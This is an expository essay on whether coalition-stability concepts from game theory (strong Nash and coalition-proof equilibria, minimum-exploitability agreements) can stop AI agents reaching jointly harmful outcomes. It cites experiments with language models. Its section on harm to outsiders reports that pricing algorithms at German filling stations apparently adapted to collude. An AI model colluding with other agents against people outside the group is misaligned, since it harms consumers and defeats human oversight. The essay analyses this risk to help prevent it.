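# Whether coalitions of AI systems can be prevented from reaching jointly harmful outcomes without external incentives

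## Games, coalitions and two kinds of harm

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. Economists have long used it to study firms, voters and states. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are software systems that act on someone's behalf, increasingly alongside other agents.

Game theory's basic test of an agreement is whether any single participant would gain by breaking it. Theorists have stricter tests for agreements that groups might break together, chiefly strong Nash equilibrium and coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. An agreement can pass such a test and still be bad, and it is far from obvious that stability against groups prevents AI agents from reaching harmful outcomes when nobody can tax, subsidise or fine them.

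### The prisoner's dilemma and its vocabulary

Two AI agents might run jobs for different companies on one shared computing cluster, where each can keep to its quota or overrun it. The agents are the *players*, the parties whose choices determine the outcome. A *strategy* is a player's plan for choosing, which can be a single action, such as "keep to the quota", or a random choice, such as "overrun with probability one half". A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for each player, such as "agent 1 keeps to its quota and agent 2 overruns".

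A *payoff*, or utility, is a number that records how good an outcome is for one player by that player's own objective. Where chance enters, players compare expected payoffs, the average over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. With "cooperate" for keeping to the quota and "defect" for overrunning it, suppose the payoffs are these, agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
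|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for agent 1 in both cases, which makes it a *strictly dominant* strategy, and the same is true for agent 2. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

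A *Nash equilibrium* is a profile from which no single player gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ, where s is the profile and s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), a standard textbook, gives an equivalent definition in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In the table above, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because an agent that switched to cooperating alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0, and it is the only one in the game.

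A *coalition* is any non-empty set of agents that can choose their strategies together. Agent 1 alone is a coalition, and so is the pair. A *deviation* is a change of strategy by a coalition while everyone outside it keeps to the agreed strategies. If both agents are defecting and both switch to cooperating, the pair has deviated, and each member gains 2.

Whether an outcome is stable depends on which coalitions can form. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) includes the list of possible coalitions in the definition of the game. Mutual defection is stable if the list contains only single agents, but not if it also contains the pair.

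The word "coalition" can mislead here because it is also a term in cooperative game theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that this field assumes coalitions have some mechanism for enforcing their agreements. The case without such a mechanism is harder, and probably more realistic for agents built by different companies. In that case, an agreement lasts only as long as its members want to keep it.

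Agents can also coordinate their randomness. A *correlated strategy* is a probability distribution over joint actions, which the agents carry out by watching a shared signal or following private recommendations. In Shoham and Leyton-Brown's Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to go to the cinema together but prefer different films. Each gets 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they end up apart. In one equilibrium, each randomises separately and expects only 2/3, since they often choose different films. If they both follow the same coin toss, each expects 1.5.

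The last term is *weakly Pareto efficient*, which describes an outcome when no other feasible outcome makes every player better off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not weakly efficient, because mutual cooperation is better for both agents. The outcome 5, 0 is unfair but weakly efficient, because no other outcome in the game gives the defecting agent more than 5. Textbooks more often use the stricter notion of Pareto optimality, which requires that no player could do better without making another worse off. An outcome worth 3, 3 is therefore weakly efficient but not Pareto optimal if the only alternative is 3, 4.

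### Who is harmed

Harm to members is an outcome that is worse for every agent, by its own objectives, than another outcome the agents could jointly bring about. Such an outcome is not weakly Pareto efficient. Mutual defection is the standard example.

The same table also describes two agents that set prices for rival petrol stations, where "cooperate" means holding the price high and "defect" means undercutting. Both agents still do better at 3, 3 than at 1, 1, but drivers pay the higher price, and the table leaves them out. This is harm to outsiders, a loss to people or systems whose consent the agents do not need. We would like the agents to reach mutual cooperation in the cluster example but not in the petrol example. No calculation on the payoffs can distinguish the two cases, because the payoffs are identical.

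*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, which match this distinction fairly well.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with identical preferences fail to act on them together. In one of the report's experiments, researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Miscoordination is always harm to members, because agents who want the same thing all lose when they fail to achieve it.

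Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* broadly, to mean any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives partly overlap and partly clash. Examples include mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and the overfishing of a lake. Conflict in this sense is close to harm to members, but not identical, because they use the strict standard, under which an outcome counts as conflict if one agent could do better without any other doing worse. Settling for payoffs of 3, 3 when 3, 4 was available is therefore conflict, even though 3, 4 is not better for both agents.

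*Collusion* is cooperation that people outside the group do not want, and it is typically secret and harmful to others. The petrol example has a real counterpart in Germany, where filling stations began adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations, and they read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude.

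Agents can also harm outsiders without colluding, when they fail to cooperate at all. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service whose quality is the lower of the two levels they choose. Humanity cares only about that quality and is "not a player in the game". Each agent cares almost as much about quality, but gets a slight extra reward for being the one that chose lower. In their example, levels run from 0 to 7, and each agent would get a payoff of 9 if both chose 7. But each has a reason to go one level below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each agent a payoff of 2 and the public the lowest possible quality.

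The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios about matters such as autonomous weapons and medical malpractice. It counts an outcome as socially optimal when it maximises the sum of the two players' payoffs. This measures harm to members, and includes harm to civilians from the drones only to the extent that the players' payoffs already reflect it.

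Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because the agents' own objectives work against the desired outcome in those cases, and more capable agents may pursue those objectives more effectively.

### What "without external incentives" leaves open

An external incentive is a tax, subsidy, price or sanction that someone other than the agents attaches to their behaviour, changing their payoffs. Ruling out such incentives still leaves other ways to influence the agents. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) divides a game into a "basic game", which contains the possible actions, the payoffs and the players' shared starting beliefs, and an "information structure", which contains what each player learns before acting. An outsider who controls only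 the information can still influence what players do, for instance by privately recommending actions to them, even though she cannot force a choice or change what results from it. The earlier lecture slides *Static Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) contrast this with mechanism design, the branch of economics that redesigns the rules of the game.

Limits on actions are also allowed. The operator of the cluster can install a scheduler that makes overruns impossible, because this removes a row and a column from the payoff matrix without changing the remaining payoffs. A fee for each overrun is not allowed, because it changes the payoffs in that row and column. Agents can also bind themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss players who take turns verifiably giving up options, as in nuclear disarmament, and programs that read one another's code and cooperate only with exact copies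 of themselves.

Payments between the agents are a borderline case. Cobben and colleagues try five interventions on their scenarios: messages, binding contracts, a mediator who recommends actions, contracts with penalties, and side payments. The first three leave the payoffs unchanged. Penalties and side payments change them, even if the agents agreed to them among themselves, so holding payoffs fixed excludes both. A penalty also usually needs an outside party to collect it.

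Designers can sometimes build agents with better objectives, but Hammond and colleagues note that this is unlikely to help when private, self-interested actors develop the agents independently and the agents act freely. For example, a hospital whose scheduling agent deals with a supplier's agent has no access to the supplier's training run. *Fixed objectives* is the assumption that whoever wants to prevent the harm cannot change what each agent tries to achieve.

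### When an AI system is a player

All of this assumes that an AI system has a payoff function. The standard justification comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern and appears in Brown University's course notes *Normal Form Games*. They show that a decision maker whose preferences meet certain reasonable conditions, such as not contradicting one another, behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. The decision maker doesn't need feelings or consciousness, so a pricing algorithm trained to raise profit qualifies well enough. Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that common learning methods which track only the agent's own utility would converge to the bad equilibrium of their service game.

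Language models acting on a written prompt are a harder case, but there is some evidence for treating them as players. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a chosen utility function into an open-source model at two levels of risk aversion, then recovered both levels from the model's choices on menus it had never seen. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains and fitted a single ranking to each model's answers in each domain. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

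Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons. The experiment measured effort at writing and involved no opponent, so it does not refute the game-theoretic model, but it suggests that one cannot fill in a payoff table by asking a language model what it prefers.

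Numerical judgments also look unreliable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that one stable utility, measured in dollars, could not reproduce the values that models assign to alternatives.

A more direct problem is that models' cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can change when the payoffs are rescaled. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number gives the same game in different units, so it should not affect cooperation. Liu and colleagues, for example, use the matrix above with each entry divided by five. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. They stated the payoffs as penalties and multiplied them by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Depending on the factor, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate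 ranged from 27% to 91%, and that of the steadiest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranged from 37% to 45%. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative".

Han and colleagues note that their prediction of no change holds only if the stated penalties are all that matters to the agent. The story and persona in the prompt may add considerations that do not scale with those penalties. Most of their models were also small, cheap versions, so stronger systems may behave more consistently. Still, a fixed payoff function poorly describes a model whose behavior shifts by 60 percentage points when the units change.

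The way a game is described can also affect whether models cooperate. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma scenarios, which described the stakes in words, both copies of a model cooperated 47% of the time on average, with Claude 4.5 Opus at 98% and Grok 4.1 Fast at 2%. When the researchers showed only the payoffs, models played the Nash equilibrium about 91% of the time. Framing had little apparent effect in a check reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which replaced the technical rules of a game about contributing to a common pot with a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B still gave about 94% of its tokens and o1-mini still mostly defected, although the check was run only once.

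The payoff model is thus reasonable for systems trained on an explicit objective but doubtful for a prompted agent whose behaviour shifts with the wording of the prompt. The coalition tests rely on this model, so they are doubtful for such agents too. An agreement that survives every deviation in theory may collapse if the agents are not acting on the payoffs in the table, and agents may cooperate where the theory predicts that they will not. The theoretical case is still worth settling first, because a guarantee that fails for ideal players is unlikely to hold for erratic ones.

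For fixed players, actions and payoffs, the question is whether a strategy profile that is stable against deviations by coalitions always leads to a harmless outcome. An outcome is harmless to the agents if no other feasible outcome would make all of them better off, and harmless to outsiders if nobody whose consent the agents don't need suffers a loss.

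## Strong Nash equilibrium

The game theorist Robert Aumann extended the Nash test from single players to groups in 1959. A strategy profile is a *strong Nash equilibrium* if no coalition can deviate so that all its members gain. In symbols, a profile s passes if there is no coalition with new strategies t for its members such that

uᵢ(t, r) > uᵢ(s) for every member i,

where r stands for the strategies of everyone outside the coalition, which stay as they were in s. Two agents form three coalitions, three agents form seven, and twenty agents form 1,048,575, because n agents form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups.

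In Aumann's version, a deviation counts only if every member of the coalition gains, so one member who would only break even blocks it. Currarini and Marini (2002), in *A Conjectural Cooperative Equilibrium for Strategic Form Games*, use the same name for a stricter concept, in which a deviation counts if at least one member gains and none loses. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, call that version "super strong" and note that some classes of games have strong equilibria but no super strong ones. An outcome that gives two players 3 and 3 when they could have had 3 and 4 can pass Aumann's test but fails the stricter one, so Aumann's version is the one that matches harm to members.

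The definition also assumes that a deviating coalition expects no reaction from anyone else, which Currarini and Marini call "zero conjectures". In their example of neighbours who share a garden, whether one neighbour shirks depends on whether she expects the others to keep cleaning the garden or abandon it. Aumann's assumption suits agents that choose simultaneously or cannot observe one another, but it is much less suitable for agents that can see a deviation and respond to it.

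### Why it excludes harm to members

Every strong Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium and is weakly Pareto efficient, meaning that no other profile makes every agent better off. The proof uses only the smallest and largest coalitions. Each single agent is a coalition, so no agent can gain by deviating alone, which makes the profile a Nash equilibrium. All the agents together are also a coalition, and they can move to any profile in the game. If another profile made every agent better off, they could deviate to it together, and the original profile would not be a strong equilibrium.

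Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017), in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium*, extend this condition to every coalition between a single agent and the full group. No coalition can find a joint change that all its members prefer while the others' strategies stay fixed. Agents that play a strong equilibrium therefore avoid harm to members. The condition doesn't count losses to outsiders, so it doesn't rule out harm to them.

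The guarantee covers only the joint moves that the definition allows. In the usual version, players randomise separately, even inside a coalition. Suppose the couple from the Battle of the Sexes can also stay at home, which is worth 1.4 to each if both do, while each still gets 0 if they end up apart. Staying at home is then a strong Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by going out alone, and if they randomise separately, they end up apart too often for both to expect more than 1.4. But both would do better by tossing a shared coin to choose between the two films, which would give each an average of 1.5. Liu and colleagues allow for this by letting a deviating coalition use correlated strategies as well, and the same proof then covers every outcome that a shared signal could produce.

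Limiting the size of coalitions weakens the guarantee further. Braggion and colleagues also study *k-strong* equilibria, which need to survive only coalitions of k or fewer agents, because in many practical situations only small groups can form. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, likewise consider such limits reasonable because large coalitions are hard to coordinate. But the efficiency proof relies on the coalition of all agents. Suppose three agents use an old communication protocol and get 1 each. If all three switch to a new one, they get 3 each, but an agent that switches without both of the others gets 0. No single agent or pair gains by switching, so staying with the old protocol is 2-strong, even though all three would be better off with the new one. An operator who stopped the agents from coordinating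 in groups of three would help preserve the worse outcome.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma has none

In the prisoner's dilemma, some coalition upsets each of the four pure profiles:

| Agreed profile | Payoffs | Coalition that deviates | Payoffs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | Agent 1, by defecting | 5, 0 |
| Only agent 2 defects | 0, 5 | Agent 1, by defecting | 1, 1 |
| Only agent 1 defects | 5, 0 | Agent 2, by defecting | 1, 1 |
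| Both defect | 1, 1 | Both, by cooperating | 3, 3 |

There is still no strong Nash equilibrium if the agents randomise independently. Defecting is strictly dominant, so an agent that cooperates with any positive probability gains by always defecting instead. Mutual defection is therefore the only candidate, and it fails because both agents gain if they switch to cooperation together.

Liu and colleagues prove that allowing correlated strategies does not create a strong Nash equilibrium in this game either. Suppose that, under a shared signal, both agents cooperate with probability p, only agent 1 defects with probability x, only agent 2 defects with probability y, and both defect otherwise. If agent 1 ignores the signal and always defects, it gains 2 whenever both would have cooperated and 1 whenever it alone would have cooperated, so its expected gain is 2p + y. By the same reasoning, agent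 2's is 2p + x. Both gains are zero only if p, x and y are all zero, in which case both agents always defect. The pair would then gain by cooperating, so under every correlated strategy, agent 1, agent 2 or the pair has a reason to deviate.

Liu and colleagues trace the failure to the fact that one player can belong to several coalitions with incompatible objectives. Here, each agent belongs to the pair and to a coalition containing only itself. The agreement has to avoid mutual defection to satisfy the pair, but it has to let each agent defect to satisfy that agent alone.

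Such conflicts can also arise when the outcome is efficient. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can each share a data cache with one partner, and two agents are matched if they choose each other. A match between A and B gives A 2 and B 1, a match between B and C gives B 2 and C 1, and a match between C and A gives C 2 and A 1. An unmatched agent gets 0. If A and B are matched, B and C both gain by matching with each other instead. C and A then both gain by matching, and after that A and B gain by matching again. Every match is weakly Pareto efficient, since one agent already has the most it can get, yet no pure profile is a strong equilibrium.

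A strong equilibrium must be both a Nash equilibrium and weakly efficient, so games whose Nash equilibria are all inefficient, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have none. The guarantee against harm to members is valid, but it does not help prevent harm in these games because they have no strong equilibrium.

Currarini and Marini avoid the problem by changing what deviators expect. In their *conjectural cooperative equilibrium*, a deviating coalition assumes that the remaining players will respond with their own best replies. An agent that considers defecting from mutual cooperation then expects the other to defect too, which would give it 1 instead of 3, so cooperation is stable. This assumes that the deviator moves first and the others respond, whereas two agents that submit jobs to a cluster at the same moment cannot respond to each other before the payoffs are settled. Another approach,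 coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, does not count deviations that some of the deviators would themselves go on to break.

### How hard it is to find one

A strong equilibrium can be hard to find even where one exists. Even checking a proposed profile takes more work than reading the payoff table, because a coalition can gain by randomising when no single cell would make all its members better off.

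Gatti and colleagues demonstrate this with a game of the following kind. Two agents have three actions each. If both choose their third action, each gets 1. If both choose one of their first two actions, one agent gets 5 and the other gets 0, and which agent gets 5 depends on whether their choices match. Every other combination gives both 0. No pair of actions gives both agents more than 1, but if each tosses its own coin to choose between its first two actions, each expects 2.5.

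Gatti and colleagues nevertheless found a checking method whose running time is polynomial in the size of the game when the number of agents is fixed. The bound on that time grows quickly as agents are added. With n agents and m actions each, it contains the factor m raised to the power n² + n, so the exponent is 12 for three agents and 110 for ten.

Deciding whether a game has any strong equilibrium is harder. According to Liu and colleagues, Conitzer and Sandholm (2008) showed in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that this problem is *NP-complete* even for symmetric two-player games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of any "yes" answer. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP.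 Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Their construction starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a logical formula is true. They turn the formula into a two-player game in which each player names a variable, a variable together with a truth value, or a clause of the formula, or chooses a fallback action. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly over the assignment's n truth values, and each has an expected payoff of n − 1. If the truth values left out a variable or violated a clause, a player would gain by naming that variable or clause, so only satisfying assignments give equilibria of this kind. In the only other equilibrium, both players choose the fallback action and receive a tiny payoff.

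A strong equilibrium exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. No outcome gives the two players more than 2n − 2 in total, so the pair cannot improve on n − 1 each. The fallback equilibrium is not strong, because both players could name the same truth value and get n − 1. A fast test for whether a strong equilibrium exists would therefore give a fast test for satisfiability.

With three or more players, the problem is at least as hard and probably harder. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020), in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that it is complete for the *existential theory of the reals*, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The corresponding complexity class contains NP, and a computer can solve every problem in it with a polynomial amount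 of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time.

Berthelsen and Hansen also corrected an error by Gatti and colleagues, who had concluded that the existence problem belongs to NP. Gatti and colleagues had reasoned that the equilibrium itself could serve as the proof of a "yes", since checking a profile is fast. However, a short proof may not exist, because the probabilities in a strong equilibrium may be irrational, and even rational ones might need a number of digits that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

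These are worst-case results, and typical games look easier. Braggion and colleagues show that games with a strong equilibrium in which any player randomises have measure zero among all games with the same numbers of players and actions. In a two-player game, all the payoff pairs that can occur in such an equilibrium must lie on one straight line, as the pairs 5, 0 and 0, 5 do in the coin-tossing example. After a slight random change to the payoffs, the pairs almost certainly no longer lie on one line. The search can then focus on pure profiles, and Braggion and colleagues conclude that after such small changes a strong equilibrium is easier to find in two-player games than an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

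With only a few agents, every pure profile can be tested, but usually none will be a strong Nash equilibrium. Non-existence is then a bigger obstacle than computation. Twenty agents with two actions each already have over a million pure profiles, and each profile must be tested against deviations by over a million coalitions.

### Measuring instability instead

Liu and colleagues respond to non-existence by looking for the agreement that gives coalitions the least reason to break it. They define the *coalition exploitability* of a correlated strategy π as

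max over coalitions S and joint actions b of (1/|S|) Σᵢ E[uᵢ(b, r) − uᵢ(a)].

Here a is a joint action drawn from π, r is the part of a that belongs to agents outside S, and the sum runs over the |S| members of the coalition. Coalition exploitability is the largest average gain that any coalition can obtain for its members by choosing a joint action. A *Minimum Average-Strong Equilibrium*, or MASE, is a correlated strategy that minimizes coalition exploitability.

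A MASE always exists. For any given coalition and deviation, the average gain varies continuously with the probabilities in π. A finite game has finitely many coalitions and deviations, so the largest of these gains is also a continuous function of π. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the set of possible strategies is closed and bounded. By a theorem of Weierstrass, a continuous function on such a set reaches its minimum. The theorem does not guarantee that this minimum is zero.

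Using the average gain assumes that coalition members can redistribute payoffs among themselves. If one member gains 3 and another loses 2, the average gain is positive, so Liu and colleagues count this as a reason to deviate. Without side payments, the losing member would refuse. Coalition exploitability can therefore overstate the danger, and a game may have a strong equilibrium even though its minimum exploitability is positive. A measure without transfers would use the smallest gain in each coalition, since every member has to agree. Liu and colleagues prove that closely approximating the minimum of this measure is NP-hard, even in games with few joint actions.

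In the prisoner's dilemma, four simple agreements compare as follows:

| Agreement | Largest gain for one agent | Average gain for the pair | Coalition exploitability | Expected payoff of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A coin decides whether both cooperate or both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A coin decides which agent defects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

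In the last agreement, an agent that always defects gains 1 when the coin would have made it cooperate and nothing otherwise, for an average gain of 0.5. If the pair switches to mutual cooperation, each member's average payoff rises from 2.5 to 3, which is also a gain of 0.5.

No correlated strategy can bring coalition exploitability below 0.5. Let p be the probability that both agents cooperate, q the probability that both defect, and m the probability that exactly one defects. The agents' average gain from individually switching to always defecting is 2p + m/2, and their average gain from jointly switching to cooperation is 2q + m/2. Coalition exploitability is at least as large as each of these averages, so it is at least their mean, p + q + m/2. Since p, q and m add up to 1, this mean equals 1 − m/2, which is at least 0.5. It equals 0.5 only when exactly one agent defects every time,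 and the two individual gains are then equal only if the coin is fair.

On the shared cluster, this solution means that a coin toss decides which agent may overrun its quota. This is the most stable agreement in the game and is far better for the agents than mutual defection, but it is inefficient and still harms them, because each would get 3 if both kept to their quotas.

The figure of 0.5 is also an average taken before the coin lands. Once an agent learns that it is the one to cooperate, it can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting, so its temptation rises to 1. The toss also removes the pair's shared incentive to switch to mutual cooperation. Both agents would prefer to switch before the toss, but afterwards the agent with permission to defect would lose 2. How well the agreement holds depends on when the agents see the coin, and coalition exploitability does not capture that.

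### Computing it for many agents

Minimising coalition exploitability is NP-hard in general, even if only single agents can deviate. The difficulty depends largely on which agents affect which others. Liu and colleagues represent this as a graph with one point for each agent, connecting two agents whenever both influence some agent's payoff. The relevant property is the graph's *treewidth*, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. Treewidth is 1 for a tree and N − 1 for a graph in which all N agents are connected to one another.

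Their algorithm pits a "correlator", which proposes joint actions, against a "deviator", which looks for the coalition and deviation with the largest average gain. Each repeatedly responds to the other's past choices, and the average of the correlator's proposals approaches a MASE. To reduce the computation in each round, the algorithm divides the graph into small overlapping groups of agents, solves the problem within each group and combines the solutions. The running time includes a factor of A^(treewidth + 1), where A is the number of actions per agent. Liu and colleagues also show that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of satisfiability, no algorithm can avoid this exponential dependence on treewidth.

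Suppose fifty agents stand in a row, each with two actions and a payoff that depends only on its own action and those of its immediate neighbours. The treewidth is 2 and the factor is 8. If all fifty draw on one common pool, so that each agent's use affects all the others, the treewidth is 49 and the factor is about 10¹⁵. The method scales worst in games like this, where everyone shares a resource, and overuse of a shared resource is a typical source of harm to members. The running time also grows with the number of coalitions considered. Fifty agents form 1,275 coalitions of one or two members, which is manageable, but about 10¹⁵ coalitions of any size.

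Liu and colleagues compared MASE with four standard learning algorithms on small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four algorithms ended in mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, which has one good and one bad equilibrium, all four ended in the bad one, while MASE selected the good one. In games with random payoffs, the strategies the algorithms learned were much more exposed to coalitions than MASE was. But among the correlated strategies that no single agent would abandon, the least exposed came close to MASE. The agents in those games could therefore have been nearly as safe from coalitions, and still stable against individuals, if they had settled on a different equilibrium. This isn't possible in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only profile that is stable against individuals.

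### What a positive minimum means for prevention

Liu and colleagues also calculate an *exploitability-welfare frontier*. For each tolerance ε, it gives the highest total payoff among correlated strategies from which no single agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. This payoff never falls as ε rises, and each equal increase in ε adds no more to it than the one before.

For the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, the frontier consists of two straight line segments. At a tolerance of ε = 0, only mutual defection is possible and the total is 2. The total then rises at a rate of 6 per unit of tolerance until it reaches 5 at ε = 0.5, where the fair coin decides who defects. After that it rises at two thirds per unit and reaches 6, the total for mutual cooperation, at ε = 2.

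These numbers show how large an incentive to deviate a safeguard has to withstand. A minimum of 0.5 means that under every possible agreement, some coalition gains at least 0.5 on average by breaking it, so the agents' own interests will not sustain any agreement without a safeguard. If payoffs are fixed, the safeguard has to be something like a limit on actions or a binding commitment. A safeguard for the fair-coin agreement has to withstand an average gain of 0.5, while one for mutual cooperation has to withstand a gain of 2 for either agent. The numbers are comparable only within one game, because multiplying all the payoffs by ten would also multiply these numbers by ten.

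A smaller minimum does not always mean less harm. If an operator prevents the two agents from coordinating, only individual deviations count. The minimum then falls from 0.5 to zero, but the agreement that achieves it is mutual defection.

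## Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium

A strong Nash equilibrium has to survive every joint deviation that would benefit the deviators, even one that they would immediately abandon. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a test that ignores such deviations. They considered players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. A coalition's plan to break an agreement is then also non-binding, so its members must have reason to keep to it. If one of them would gain by betraying the others, the plan does not threaten the original agreement.

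The ordinary Nash test is not enough, because a group can sometimes credibly deviate from a Nash equilibrium in a way that benefits all its members. *Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium* counts only those credible deviations.

### The recursive definition

A coalition's deviation is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group within the coalition can gain from a further deviation that is itself self-enforcing. This definition is recursive and ends at single agents, because a group of one contains no smaller group that could deviate.

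Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston define coalition-proofness recursively on the number of players. In a one-player game, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy gives the player a higher payoff.

In a two-player game, a strategy profile is self-enforcing if it is a Nash equilibrium. It is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other Nash equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff.

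The definition for n players assumes that "coalition-proof" is already defined for games with fewer players. Let s be a strategy profile and S a coalition that leaves out at least one player. If everyone outside S keeps to s, the members of S face a smaller game among themselves. The profile s is self-enforcing if, for every such S, the members' part of s is coalition-proof in their smaller game. It is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile makes all n players better off. There are six smaller games to check with three agents (three with one player and three with two) and 1,022 with ten agents.

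In *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, Moreno and Wooders (1996) prove that a profile is coalition-proof under this definition exactly when no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. Every strong Nash equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof, because it survives all joint deviations, including self-enforcing ones. Every coalition-proof equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, because a single agent's deviation always counts as self-enforcing.

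Bernheim and colleagues describe coalition-proof agreements as the efficient ones among those that enforce themselves. A strong equilibrium is weakly efficient among all feasible outcomes, whereas a coalition-proof equilibrium only has to avoid being worse for everyone than another self-enforcing agreement. An equilibrium can therefore be coalition-proof even when other outcomes would be better for everyone, if somebody would break any agreement to reach them.

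The definition also allows only members of the deviating coalition to break a deviation, and they cannot recruit anyone from outside it. *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* drops this restriction and lets some of the deviators team up with outsiders. The restriction matters for the cache-sharing agents A, B and C from the previous section. When A and B are matched, B and C can leave together, which gives B 2 and C 1. Neither B nor C can then do better by acting alone, so the deviation is self-enforcing and the match between A and B is not coalition-proof. But C would then prefer to match with A, who has just lost a partner and would agree, so the deviation by B and C would not last either. The definition still counts it as self-enforcing because A was not part of the deviating coalition.

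### Why mutual defection passes

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each agent 1, and mutual cooperation would give each 3. But an agreement to cooperate is not self-enforcing, because either agent can get 5 by defecting while the other cooperates. No other plan that would give both agents more than 1 is self-enforcing either, because defecting is strictly dominant. The pair therefore has no credible deviation from mutual defection, which makes it coalition-proof. It is also the only coalition-proof profile, because it is the only Nash equilibrium.

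The game has no strong Nash equilibrium, so an operator using that stricter test would approve no agreement. Exactly one agreement is coalition-proof, and it harms both agents. The reasoning behind coalition-proofness is sound, because two agents that cannot bind themselves would abandon a promise to cooperate. But predicting that agents will keep to an agreement is not evidence that its outcome is good, so an operator who used coalition-proofness to certify safety would approve the harmful outcome that certification was supposed to prevent.

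A single agent breaks the better agreement in the prisoner's dilemma, but in larger groups a smaller coalition can break an agreement that no individual would break alone. Moreno and Wooders describe a three-player game with three outcomes that each give one player 2 and the others nothing. If the players use a shared random signal to rotate among these outcomes, each expects 2/3, and nobody gains by deviating alone. But when the signal favours player 2, for example, players 1 and 3 can both defect, which gives them 1 each and player 2 a loss of 2. Moreno and Wooders prove that every plan that gives all three players more than zero can be broken in this way. An agreement that gives everyone zero is therefore coalition-proof when the players may use shared signals, although all three would prefer the rotation.

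Stopping pairs from conferring would help to preserve a good outcome here, whereas stopping large groups from coordinating preserved a bad one in the earlier example of the three agents with an old communication protocol.

### Games that dominance solves

The prisoner's dilemma belongs to a larger class of games in which the coalition-proof test always selects the same outcome as individual self-interest. An action is *strictly dominated* if the player has another strategy, possibly a random mixture of actions, that does better whatever the others do. After we delete every strictly dominated action from a game, some of the remaining actions may become strictly dominated because the actions that made them worthwhile are gone. We delete those too, and repeat until no strictly dominated actions remain. A game is *dominance-solvable* if this process leaves exactly one action for each player.

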